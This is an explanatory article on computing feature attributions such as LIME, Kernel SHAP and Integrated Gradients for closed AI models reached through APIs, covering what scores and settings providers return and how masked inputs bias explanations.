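# Explaining AI models that can be reached only through an API: feature attribution without retraining or changing the model

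## What is a feature attribution, and what does computing one require from a model?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. These parts, or features, may be the words of a text, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. A positive score means that the feature pushed the model towards the output, a negative score that it pushed the other way, and a score near zero that it made little difference. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imagine a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. An attribution gives "sneeze" and "headache" positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one, and a doctor can compare these scores with what she knows about flu.

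Casper, Kolt and colleagues observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that most academic work on evaluating AI systems has used models whose parameters are openly available. Many of the most used models are now closed, meaning that their developers do not publish them and outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), which accepts an input and returns an output. To compute an attribution for such a model, outsiders have to change the input and see how the output changes.

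### Logits, tokens and probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, say "tumour" and "healthy". For each class $c$ it computes a raw score $z_c$, the logit, and a function known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives each class 50%, and a gap of 3 gives the leading class about 95%.

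A large language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens that could come next. It receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a logit for each possible next token. GPT-5 has about 200,000 to choose from, according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, an article in the newsletter Mindful Modeler. The article uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens long because "Krusty" is split into "Kr" and "usty". The most likely next token is "No", with a log probability of −1.018, or a probability of about 36%. A feature attribution explains the "No" by dividing its log probability among the eight input tokens. For a longer answer, Captum, an open-source attribution library, uses the sum of the answer tokens' log probabilities, which it computes by appending those tokens to the prompt one at a time.

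The attribution depends on which output number it explains. Softmax computes each class's probability from the logits of all the classes, so one class's probability can fall only because another's logit has risen. For that reason, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) made logits the default target in *Interpreto*, their explanation library for language models.

### Black-box and white-box access

Casper and colleagues borrow their terms from software testing. Black-box access lets a user design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a given input) and gradients. It also lets the user train the model further. Grey-box access is anything between the two.

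Researchers disagree on whether log probabilities count as black-box or grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as grey-box access, as a limited view of the model's internals. Writers on attribution tend to count them as ordinary output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes one of the main methods as needing "only black-box access", although the function that the method queries returns a logit. A method labelled "black-box" can therefore still be unusable with an API that returns only text.

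Gradient methods need white-box access on any definition. The gradient of a score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes very slightly, and software computes it by working back from the output through every layer, using the weights and activations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature; in a deep network the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. Plain gradients can miss a feature that obviously mattered. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that: at $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the climb. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight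 line from the baseline to the real input $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The resulting scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, and the method takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations. For text, the methods also need access to the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so the methods differentiate with respect to these vectors. Captum therefore accepts only gradient methods that attach to one of the model's layers when the input is text.

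### A scan with three patches

Black-box methods replace the gradient with an experiment in which they hide some features, query the model again and compare the outputs. Hiding a feature this way is called masking, and a mask is a list of ones and zeros that records which features remain visible.

Suppose a classifier labels brain scans "tumour" or "healthy", as in the opening illustration of Sridhar, Xue and Wong's *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), and a scan has three patches. The model's score, the tumour logit minus the healthy logit, is the sum of the visible patches' values. Patch 1 shows the tumour and is worth +4, patch 2 shows healthy-looking tissue and is worth −1, and patch 3 is irrelevant and is worth 0.

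| Visible patches | Score | Probability of "tumour" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 98% |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 95% |

Hiding patch 2 always raises the score by 1, but it raises the probability by 3 percentage points when the tumour patch is visible and by 23 when it is hidden. An attribution of the probability would therefore have to account for an interaction between patches 1 and 2 that does not exist in the score.

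### LIME

Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the model near one input with a linear model simple enough to read.

The user first chooses features that a person can recognise. For text, these are words. For an image, they are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels that software identifies. LIME then draws random masks that vary in how many features they keep and which ones. For each mask $z$, it builds the masked input. The original version greys out the hidden superpixels. For text, the usual practice is to delete the hidden word or replace it with a placeholder such as "UNK", according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and methods based on it. The model scores every masked input, and LIME records each score $f(z)$ with its mask.

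Masks that hide little say more about the neighbourhood of the original input, so LIME gives them more weight:

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the mask and the full input, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight decreases as $D$ grows. If $D$ is the Euclidean distance between masks, $D^2$ is the number of hidden features. With $\sigma = 1$, the weight is 1 for the complete scan, 0.37 with one patch hidden, 0.14 with two, and 0.05 with all three.

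The last step is a weighted regression. LIME looks for the linear model

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

that minimises the sum of $\pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$ over the sampled masks, usually with a cap on how many features may have a non-zero coefficient. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. On the three-patch scan the score is exactly linear in the mask, so an uncapped fit returns 4, −1 and 0 whatever the weights, provided the sample contains enough different masks to tell the patches apart.

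Ribeiro and colleagues used feature attributions to find a problem that a classifier's accuracy had not revealed. The classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but the attributions for one post fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

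The LIME paper also describes two limits of the method. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of present and absent patches can express the reason. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, a linear fit may misdescribe it. Knab and colleagues add that LIME is unstable in practice, because it draws its masks at random and two runs on the same input can give noticeably different scores.

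### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Real models seldom add up as neatly as the three-patch scan. For example, a score might be 1 when two features are both visible and 0 otherwise, as with two words that mean something only together. LIME, run on all four masks with $\sigma = 1$ and no cap, gives each feature about 0.73. These sum to 1.46, but revealing both features raises the score by only 1. Even with the intercept included, the fitted model gives 0.93 for the full input, where the true score is 1. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) trace such failures to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb.

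Game theory had an older answer. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the joint payoff of a group among its members. Applied to a model, the members are the $d$ features, which form the set $N$, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

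The bracket is the change in score when feature $i$ is added to the features already visible. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ if all the features are added in random order. A feature's Shapley value is thus the average change in score from adding it, over all possible orders.

Patch 1 of the scan can be added to four sets of patches. Adding it to the empty set (weight 1/3) changes the score from 0 to 4. Adding it to patch 2 alone (weight 1/6) changes the score from −1 to 3, to patch 3 alone (weight 1/6) from 0 to 4, and to both (weight 1/3) from −1 to 3. Every change is 4, so the weighted average is 4. The same calculation gives −1 for patch 2 and 0 for patch 3. The three values sum to 3, the score of the full scan (3) minus that of the empty one (0). The formula gives 1/2 to each of the two features that count only together.

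The shares add up to the total for every model, a property known as efficiency or completeness. Sarpong and Commey restate Shapley's theorem that this formula is the only rule that meets this condition together with three others: interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes the score gets zero, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each.

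The drawback is the number of masks. Three patches have $2^3 = 8$, as in the table, while 20 features have more than a million, and beyond that Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, gets round this by a regression. It fits the same linear model $g(z)$ as LIME but replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

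where $|z|$ is the number of visible features. They proved that with these weights, and with every mask included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The regression route itself is older: *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits it to a paper of 1988 by Charnes and others.

The weights are largest for masks that show very few features or nearly all of them. With ten features, a mask that shows one feature or hides one has weight 0.1, while a mask that shows five has weight 0.0014, seventy times less. For the empty and full masks, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. This means that $\phi_0$ must equal the score of the empty input, and $\phi_0$ plus all the attributions must equal the score of the full one. Software can enforce these conditions exactly or approximately. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, mentions using a large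 constant, such as a million, in place of infinity.

A user of Kernel SHAP queries the model on the empty and the full input, samples a manageable number of other masks, favoring those with high weight, queries the model on each, and solves the regression. The result is an estimate that reaches the exact Shapley values as the number of queries approaches $2^d$. On the three-patch scan, all six partial masks have the same weight, 1/3, and a linear model fits them exactly, with coefficients 4, −1 and 0.

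### What a masked input stands for

LIME and Kernel SHAP share an assumption that neither regression can check: that the model's score on a masked input tells us what the model would do without the hidden features. Most models have no such mode of operation. They need a value for every feature, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), so whoever hides a feature has to put something in its place. They counted 26 explanation methods that simulate removal in one way or another. LIME for images inserts a fixed grey. Kernel SHAP averages the model's output over values taken from other examples:

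$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ are the visible features of the input and $X_{\bar S}$ are substitutes for the rest.

This formula is already an approximation. Lundberg and Lee start with an average over only those values of the hidden features that could plausibly occur with the visible ones, which is hard to compute. If the features are independent of one another, values from any example can be used. If the model is also linear, a single average value is enough. Neither condition holds for models that take images or sentences as input.

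A feature's attribution can depend on the value substituted for it. Sarpong and Commey take the product $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). Each feature receives 1/2 with the baseline (0, 0), but the second receives all the credit with the baseline (1, 0). Both results are valid because they compare the input with different baselines. A more serious problem arises when the substitute itself disturbs the model. Sridhar and colleagues note that attribution methods commonly assume masking only removes information, while real models often react to the masking as well. The assumption holds by construction in the three-patch scan, since a hidden patch adds 0 to the score and leaves the other patches' contributions unchanged.

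### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be convincing even if it misrepresents the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that papers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

Suppose someone explains the model's score for the scan with attributions of 3, 0 and 0. They add up to the right total and give all the credit to the tumour, as a radiologist would. But they imply that hiding patch 2 would change nothing, when it would raise the model's score from 3 to 4. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation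 to be the model's real reasons.

Human approval therefore cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

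The same caution applies to the explanation that is easiest to get from a language model, its own account of why it produced an output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that such rationales justify an output without isolating the inputs that influenced it, and that they are not guaranteed to be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between tasks and even between inputs, because no summary of a complex model can match it everywhere. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition that fits this view and has two conditions. First, the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input. The scores 3, 0 and 0 fail this condition for any tolerance below 1. Second, the model's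 training must have covered the kind of intervention used. If the training data contained no masked inputs, an attribution can fail this second condition even when its arithmetic is exact.

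## What do current model APIs return, and what do they refuse?

LIME and Kernel SHAP need a number from the model for every masked input, so whether outsiders can use them on a closed model depends on what its provider returns and which settings it accepts. As of late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns text without scores. Some of the company's older and cheaper models return some scores, and several companies have launched a new kind of service that gives probabilities for a short list of preset answers.

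### Levels of access

Weights give the most access. Anyone who has them can compute gradients, run every black-box method, and retrain or redesign the model to cope better with missing features. The model also stays the same for as long as the user keeps the file. Running an open-weight model can take a single command, which is how Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026) run a compressed copy of Google's Gemma 4 in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*.

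When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the provider trains a copy on the customer's examples and keeps the weights on its own servers, so the customer still has no access to gradients. The customer can include masked inputs among the examples, which should make the copy's scores on such inputs more trustworthy. However, the resulting explanation describes the copy, which may use its inputs differently from the original model.

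Even without any training, an API that returned every logit would let black-box methods explain any possible next token and would allow corrections that adjust all the scores together. For a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this would mean returning 800 kilobytes for each token in the answer, at four bytes per logit.

Text APIs that return scores usually return far fewer: the log probability of the chosen token and those of a few runners-up. For two tokens $a$ and $b$ on the list, this is enough to recover the gap between their logits, because the softmax denominator cancels:

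$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$$

When masking pushes a token off the list, the regression has no exact score to use for that mask. In the "Krusty Krab" example, "No" had a log probability of −1.018. Suppose that hiding "Krusty" drops "No" from a list of five tokens whose last entry has a probability of 2%. "No" then has a probability of at most 2%, or a log probability of at most −3.9, so hiding the word lowered its log probability by at least 2.9 and possibly much more.

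Sampled text alone is the lowest level of access. Black-box methods still work at this level, but the researcher first has to make a score, for example by counting how often an answer recurs or by applying a scoring function to the text.

Two further settings matter at any level below weights. Temperature, written $T$, divides the logits before softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

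At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and as $T$ approaches 0 nearly all the probability goes to the most probable token. A researcher comparing the outputs for a full and a masked input wants a low temperature, because otherwise the outputs may differ by chance. Prefill lets the caller write the beginning of the model's answer. On a chat API, Captum's way of scoring a long answer needs prefill as well as log probabilities. Without prefill, the model generates its own answer, and the researcher can't measure how probable the original one would have been.

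### OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the model does not support log probabilities, a custom temperature or a custom top_p (a setting that excludes unlikely tokens from sampling). It also has no "none" setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

In its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI says to leave out the temperature, top_p and log probability parameters whenever reasoning effort is set to anything other than "none". Developers always have to leave them out for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, because reasoning can't be turned off in those models. Since it can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the guide implies, but doesn't state, that these three return log probabilities when they answer without reasoning.

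The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, also rejects the "none" setting, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If OpenAI has kept the GPT-6 rule, this model returns no log probabilities either.

Reports about the GPT-5 series suggest that it is worth testing an API before planning an experiment around it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant surveyed four models. All of them returned the log probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, but on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 any request for two or more ended in a server error. Another participant later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A request that gave the number of alternatives but left out a separate field returned no log probabilities, even though it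 succeeded.

The chosen token's log probability is a poor substitute for a list of log probabilities for several candidate tokens. If the full input produces "No" and a masked input produces "Yes" with a probability of 74%, the probability of "No" on the masked input could be anywhere from almost zero to 26%.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from all remaining customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. GPT-4o retires on 14 January, so a copy trained just before the deadline would run for little more than a week. The newest models do not support fine-tuning.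 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page marks it as unsupported, and TrustList reports the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's current documentation, including its *GPT-6.2* page, lists the fine-tuning guides under "Legacy APIs".

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic has withdrawn settings model by model. In April 2026, a developer moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that setting any temperature other than the default now caused an error. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed on 7 October. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, code written for Haiku 4.5 can break on it because requests that set the temperature or prefill the model's answer can return an error.

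Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to be an exception that still accepts non-default temperatures, since Anthropic notes that the model's text may lack the company's watermark if a request sets one.

Claude Fable 5.2, launched on 9 November, reasons before every answer, and users can't turn this off. Anthropic doesn't mention temperature in its launch entry, so a test request is the safest way to find out whether the model accepts it. Anthropic announced no changes between late September and early November that add log probabilities to any model.

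A developer who requested log probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got the error "Logprobs is not supported for the current model". In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, the developer reports the same error with seemingly every model tried through Google's own software library, and asks which models do support log probabilities.

### Scores for preset answers

Since October 2026 OpenAI has sold a separate service, the Decisions API, that does return numbers. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a fast way to ask GPT-6 Luna "questions with bounded answers". The developer supplies text, images or structured data, along with a question and its permitted answers. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists three kinds of result: the estimated probability that a condition is true, a choice among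 the developer's options, and a rating on an ordered scale.

LIME and Kernel SHAP need a number like an estimated probability, but the early examples are less encouraging. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) submitted a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals. The API returned a probability of 0.0. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so rounding or some other rule must change the value before the API returns it.

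Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, reports that Willison also found that OpenAI's service and an earlier one, Jev, both return 1.0 or 0.0 for yes-or-no questions. Google's equivalent gave him graded values such as 0.92 and 0.05. Google's service runs on its own model, Gemini Decision 1, and accepts text, images and audio, according to *The Gemini Decisions API Scores Options Instead of Writing Text* (2026).

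For attribution, the difference is large. If a probability $p$ comes from a softmax over "yes" and "no", the gap between the two logits is

$$z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A value of 0.92 gives a gap of 2.4, and 0.05 gives −2.9. A value of 1.0 gives positive infinity and 0.0 gives negative infinity, so the original gap can't be recovered.

Rounding each probability in the table for the three-patch brain scan to 0 or 1, with 50% counted as 0, changes the attribution. The score becomes 1 whenever the tumour patch is visible and 0 whenever it is hidden, so the Shapley values are 1, 0 and 0. The healthy-looking patch gets a value of 0, although it lowered the original score by 1. The arithmetic alone thus produces the same pattern as the plausible but unfaithful explanation 3, 0, 0.

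OpenAI's other result types may carry more detail. A manager at Box, a storage company and early customer, describes sending "lower-confidence cases" to human reviewers, which suggests some graded measure behind a choice. A rating on a scale with many levels would also show changes too small to flip a yes-or-no answer. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* describes a similar service, still in preview, that returns probabilities and confidence values so customers can set their own thresholds.

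However good the numbers from Gemini Decision 1 are, an attribution computed from them explains only that model. A Gemini model that writes text may weigh the same input differently.

The table puts the models and services in rough order of access, from most to least.

| Model or service | Scores returned | Custom temperature | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, such as Gemma 4 | All logits, plus gradients | Yes | Depends on the model |
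| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, until 14 January 2027 | Top few log probabilities | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Chosen token's log probability; alternatives unreliable | Accepted in developers' tests | Off for these requests |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Log probabilities implied when reasoning is off | Implied when reasoning is off | Optional |
| Gemini Decision 1 | Graded probabilities for preset answers | Not applicable | Not stated |
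| OpenAI Decisions API | 0 or 1 reported for yes-or-no questions; choices; ratings | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None announced | Yes | Optional |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None announced | Can cause an error | On by default |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None announced | Not stated | Always |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably none | Probably not | Always |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | No | Always |

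### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before the visible answer, and most of that reasoning never reaches the user. According to its API reference, OpenAI offers a concise or a detailed summary. A response from Claude Haiku 5.5 can begin with reasoning blocks, but Anthropic omits their text unless the developer asks for a summary.

This makes attribution harder even where an API returns scores. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the hidden reasoning and $y$ the answer. The probability of the answer is an average over everything that the model might have thought on the way:

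$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, the log probability of its visible answer depends on the one chain of reasoning it happened to produce. Suppose that 70% of a model's chains on a certain scan conclude "tumour", and that the model then writes the conclusion it has reached with 99% probability. A single query would give "tumour" a probability of either 99% or 1%, although the true figure is about 70%. The researcher would still have to average over many queries to estimate that figure, even with log probabilities.

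Holding the reasoning fixed while changing the input would avoid the averaging. Anthropic lets developers send reasoning blocks back to the model in later turns, but with Claude Fable 5.2 the request fails if the developer has edited an earlier message, the tools or the standing instructions and then returns a block from a later turn. To remove a sentence from an earlier message, a developer therefore has to leave the reasoning out and let the model think again. The new answer then reflects both the missing sentence and the new reasoning, and their effects can't be separated.

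### Reasons and complaints

The entries that announce these limits do not explain them. But when OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding its models' reasoning. The usual worry is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reasoning text is useful for distillation because it contains worked solutions as well as answers. Log probabilities also help because the competitor's model can learn from how likely the alternative words were, as well as from the word that was sampled.

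Some of Anthropic's measures fit this worry. The company has a refusal category named "reasoning_extraction", and since late September it has charged for requests that the model refuses on this ground before producing any output. Reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or a linked account. Protection against copying explains the loss of control over temperature less well, since a competitor can train on text sampled at the default setting.

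Developers mostly complain about the practical consequences. One had used log probabilities to judge how far to trust a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, and lost them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Someone replying in that thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models had never offered them, starting with o1-preview. Based only on their own observations, the same developer suspects that even the older models' log probabilities come from a separate calculation that conceals some tokens. If so, an attribution that treats these numbers as the model's own softmax output would be distorted too.

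The developer who moved to Claude Opus 4.7 objected mainly to the timing, because the old settings stopped working on the day of the switch. The developer had used a temperature of 0 to keep outputs nearly repeatable and asked what others were using instead. A participant in the GPT-5.2 thread complained about ambiguity and wanted OpenAI either to make log probabilities work on every model that accepts the parameter or to return an error saying they are prohibited.

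### Other routes to the same models

Cloud companies resell many closed models, and the limits can differ by seller. OpenAI's models have been available through Amazon's hosted-model service, Bedrock, since June 2026, with features that vary by region. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and at least one of its older tools still works on Bedrock although Anthropic's own API now rejects it. The fine-tuning closure applies to OpenAI's self-serve platform. A cloud company may offer fine-tuning on its own terms, but usually only for certain models, so a researcher has to check the exact model and region.

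None of these routes gives access to a closed model's weights. Researchers who need gradients, or who want to retrain a model on masked inputs and study it freely, must use an open-weight model, and their findings will be about that model rather than the closed one.

### When a model disappears

Researchers can repeat an attribution made through an API, or test it with new masks, only while the provider still offers the same model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which many published experiments on black-box explanation have used, along with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.1 will follow on 1 April 2027. These shutdowns will remove several of the OpenAI models that still return log probabilities.

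OpenAI gave three months' notice when it announced the end of GPT-4o on 14 October. Its stated minimum is six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Anthropic gave two months' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, announcing on 30 September that it would retire the model on 30 November. Some customers may be able to keep a model by arranging dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team, but other researchers would then need the same arrangement to check the result.

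OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o. A researcher can rerun the old experiment on it, but the results would not prove the earlier attribution right or wrong, because the two models may use the same words differently.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind "chat-latest", which points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. On 25 September 2026, the company fixed an image-encoding fault that had weakened the image understanding of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and it advised customers with affected uses to rerun their evaluations. Image attributions computed for these two models before that date describe a system that no longer exists. Dated versions with their own identifiers, such as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, give some protection, but GPT-6 Astra has only the general name.

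Researchers can preserve part of an experiment by storing every masked input with the response, the settings and the date. Others can then refit the regression, change LIME's weights or apply a new correction to the stored scores. They can't test new masks after the provider shuts down the model, and if the original experiment recorded only text, they can't recover the text's probabilities.

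## Why do models misjudge masked inputs, and what does that do to an explanation?

Replacing a feature with a black square, a placeholder word or a column average often produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. Predictions on such inputs tend to drift towards particular classes. Researchers call this drift missingness bias when it is caused by the masking itself rather than the loss of information.

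### Mazes, crosswords and cartons

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and divided each into 16-by-16-pixel squares. They blacked out more and more squares and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it.

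The predictions for the intact photographs were spread about evenly across the classes. When half of each image was black, they were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The prediction for one picture of a flatworm was crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

The researchers blacked out squares of the photographs in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. The predictions changed quickly in all three cases, even when the background went first, so losing the subject of the photograph can't explain the changes. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions had nothing to do with the original ones.

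Filling the masked areas with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over, so blurring doesn't fully remove a feature. The bias also appeared with irregular superpixels and in several other convolutional networks, and it weakened only with very large squares. A vision transformer, which treats an image as a set of separate patches, showed much less bias. Deleting patches inside the model reduced it further, but an API doesn't allow that.

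The maze and crossword predictions suggest that one cause is the model responding to the mask's pattern as if it were part of the image. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that blacking out randomly scattered squares hurt ResNet-50's accuracy more than blacking out the most salient ones. Salient squares tend to lie next to each other, while scattered ones form a grid that looks like a crossword. The amount of drift therefore depends on the pattern of the mask as well as on the number of hidden features.

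A model can also treat the fill value as evidence for a class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that replacing the important values in a time series, such as a series of sensor readings, changed a classifier's predictions for some classes but barely affected others. They suspect that a classifier can learn to associate a value such as zero with one class. Replacing the evidence for that class with zeros would then strengthen the prediction instead of weakening it.

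### What happened to LIME

Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with 1,000 masks per image and eight fill colours for the masked squares, including black, white and pure red. For each pair of colours, they compared the two lists of most important squares and found that they agreed barely more than random lists would. The model and the photograph were the same each time, so the explanation depended largely on a colour that the user has no principled way to choose.

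They also tried a common test of explanations, which masks the top-ranked features and counts how often the prediction changes. They compared LIME's ranking for the network with a ranking for a network of the same design trained from a different random start, a ranking for the vision transformer and a random ranking. On ResNet-50, all four changed the prediction about equally often. This is weaker evidence against the explanations themselves than the experiment with colours, because the test also masks features, and the black squares may have changed the prediction whichever features they covered.

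### The brain scan

Transformers can also misjudge masked inputs. In Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan example, a vision transformer correctly predicts "tumour" on the full scan, and again when the researchers leave only some of the relevant patches visible. When they black out irrelevant patches instead, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

Across many scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers did not mask the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. The bias depended strongly on the mask rate, the share of features that are masked. Hiding irrelevant tissue would make this classifier's tumour prediction disappear, so an attribution method that queries it would score that tissue as supporting the diagnosis.

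### Language models

Evidence from current language models suggests that masking text is less straightforward than Jain and colleagues thought in 2022. They regarded text as the easy case because words can simply be deleted from a sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from several sets of language tasks and compared eight models' answers before and after. In one task, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

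| Model | Most frequent answer, intact MNLI | Most frequent answer, nouns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 65% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 63% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 38% | 44% |

They separated this drift from lost information by subtracting each answer's average score over all the masked items before picking the highest. This removes any constant preference for one answer. Without nouns, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 28.2 points, but by only 20.9 after the subtraction, so about a quarter of the drop came from a constant preference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance before the subtraction and 49% after it. The calculation needs scores for the answers, which Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not return.

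The drift can also favor one answer. In BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions with supporting passages, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged only the passages. Most of the models then answered "yes" by default. They still got 97% to 100% of the "yes" questions right, and almost all their errors were on questions whose correct answer was "no". An attribution would therefore assign the passages little importance for a correct "yes" and a great deal for a correct "no".

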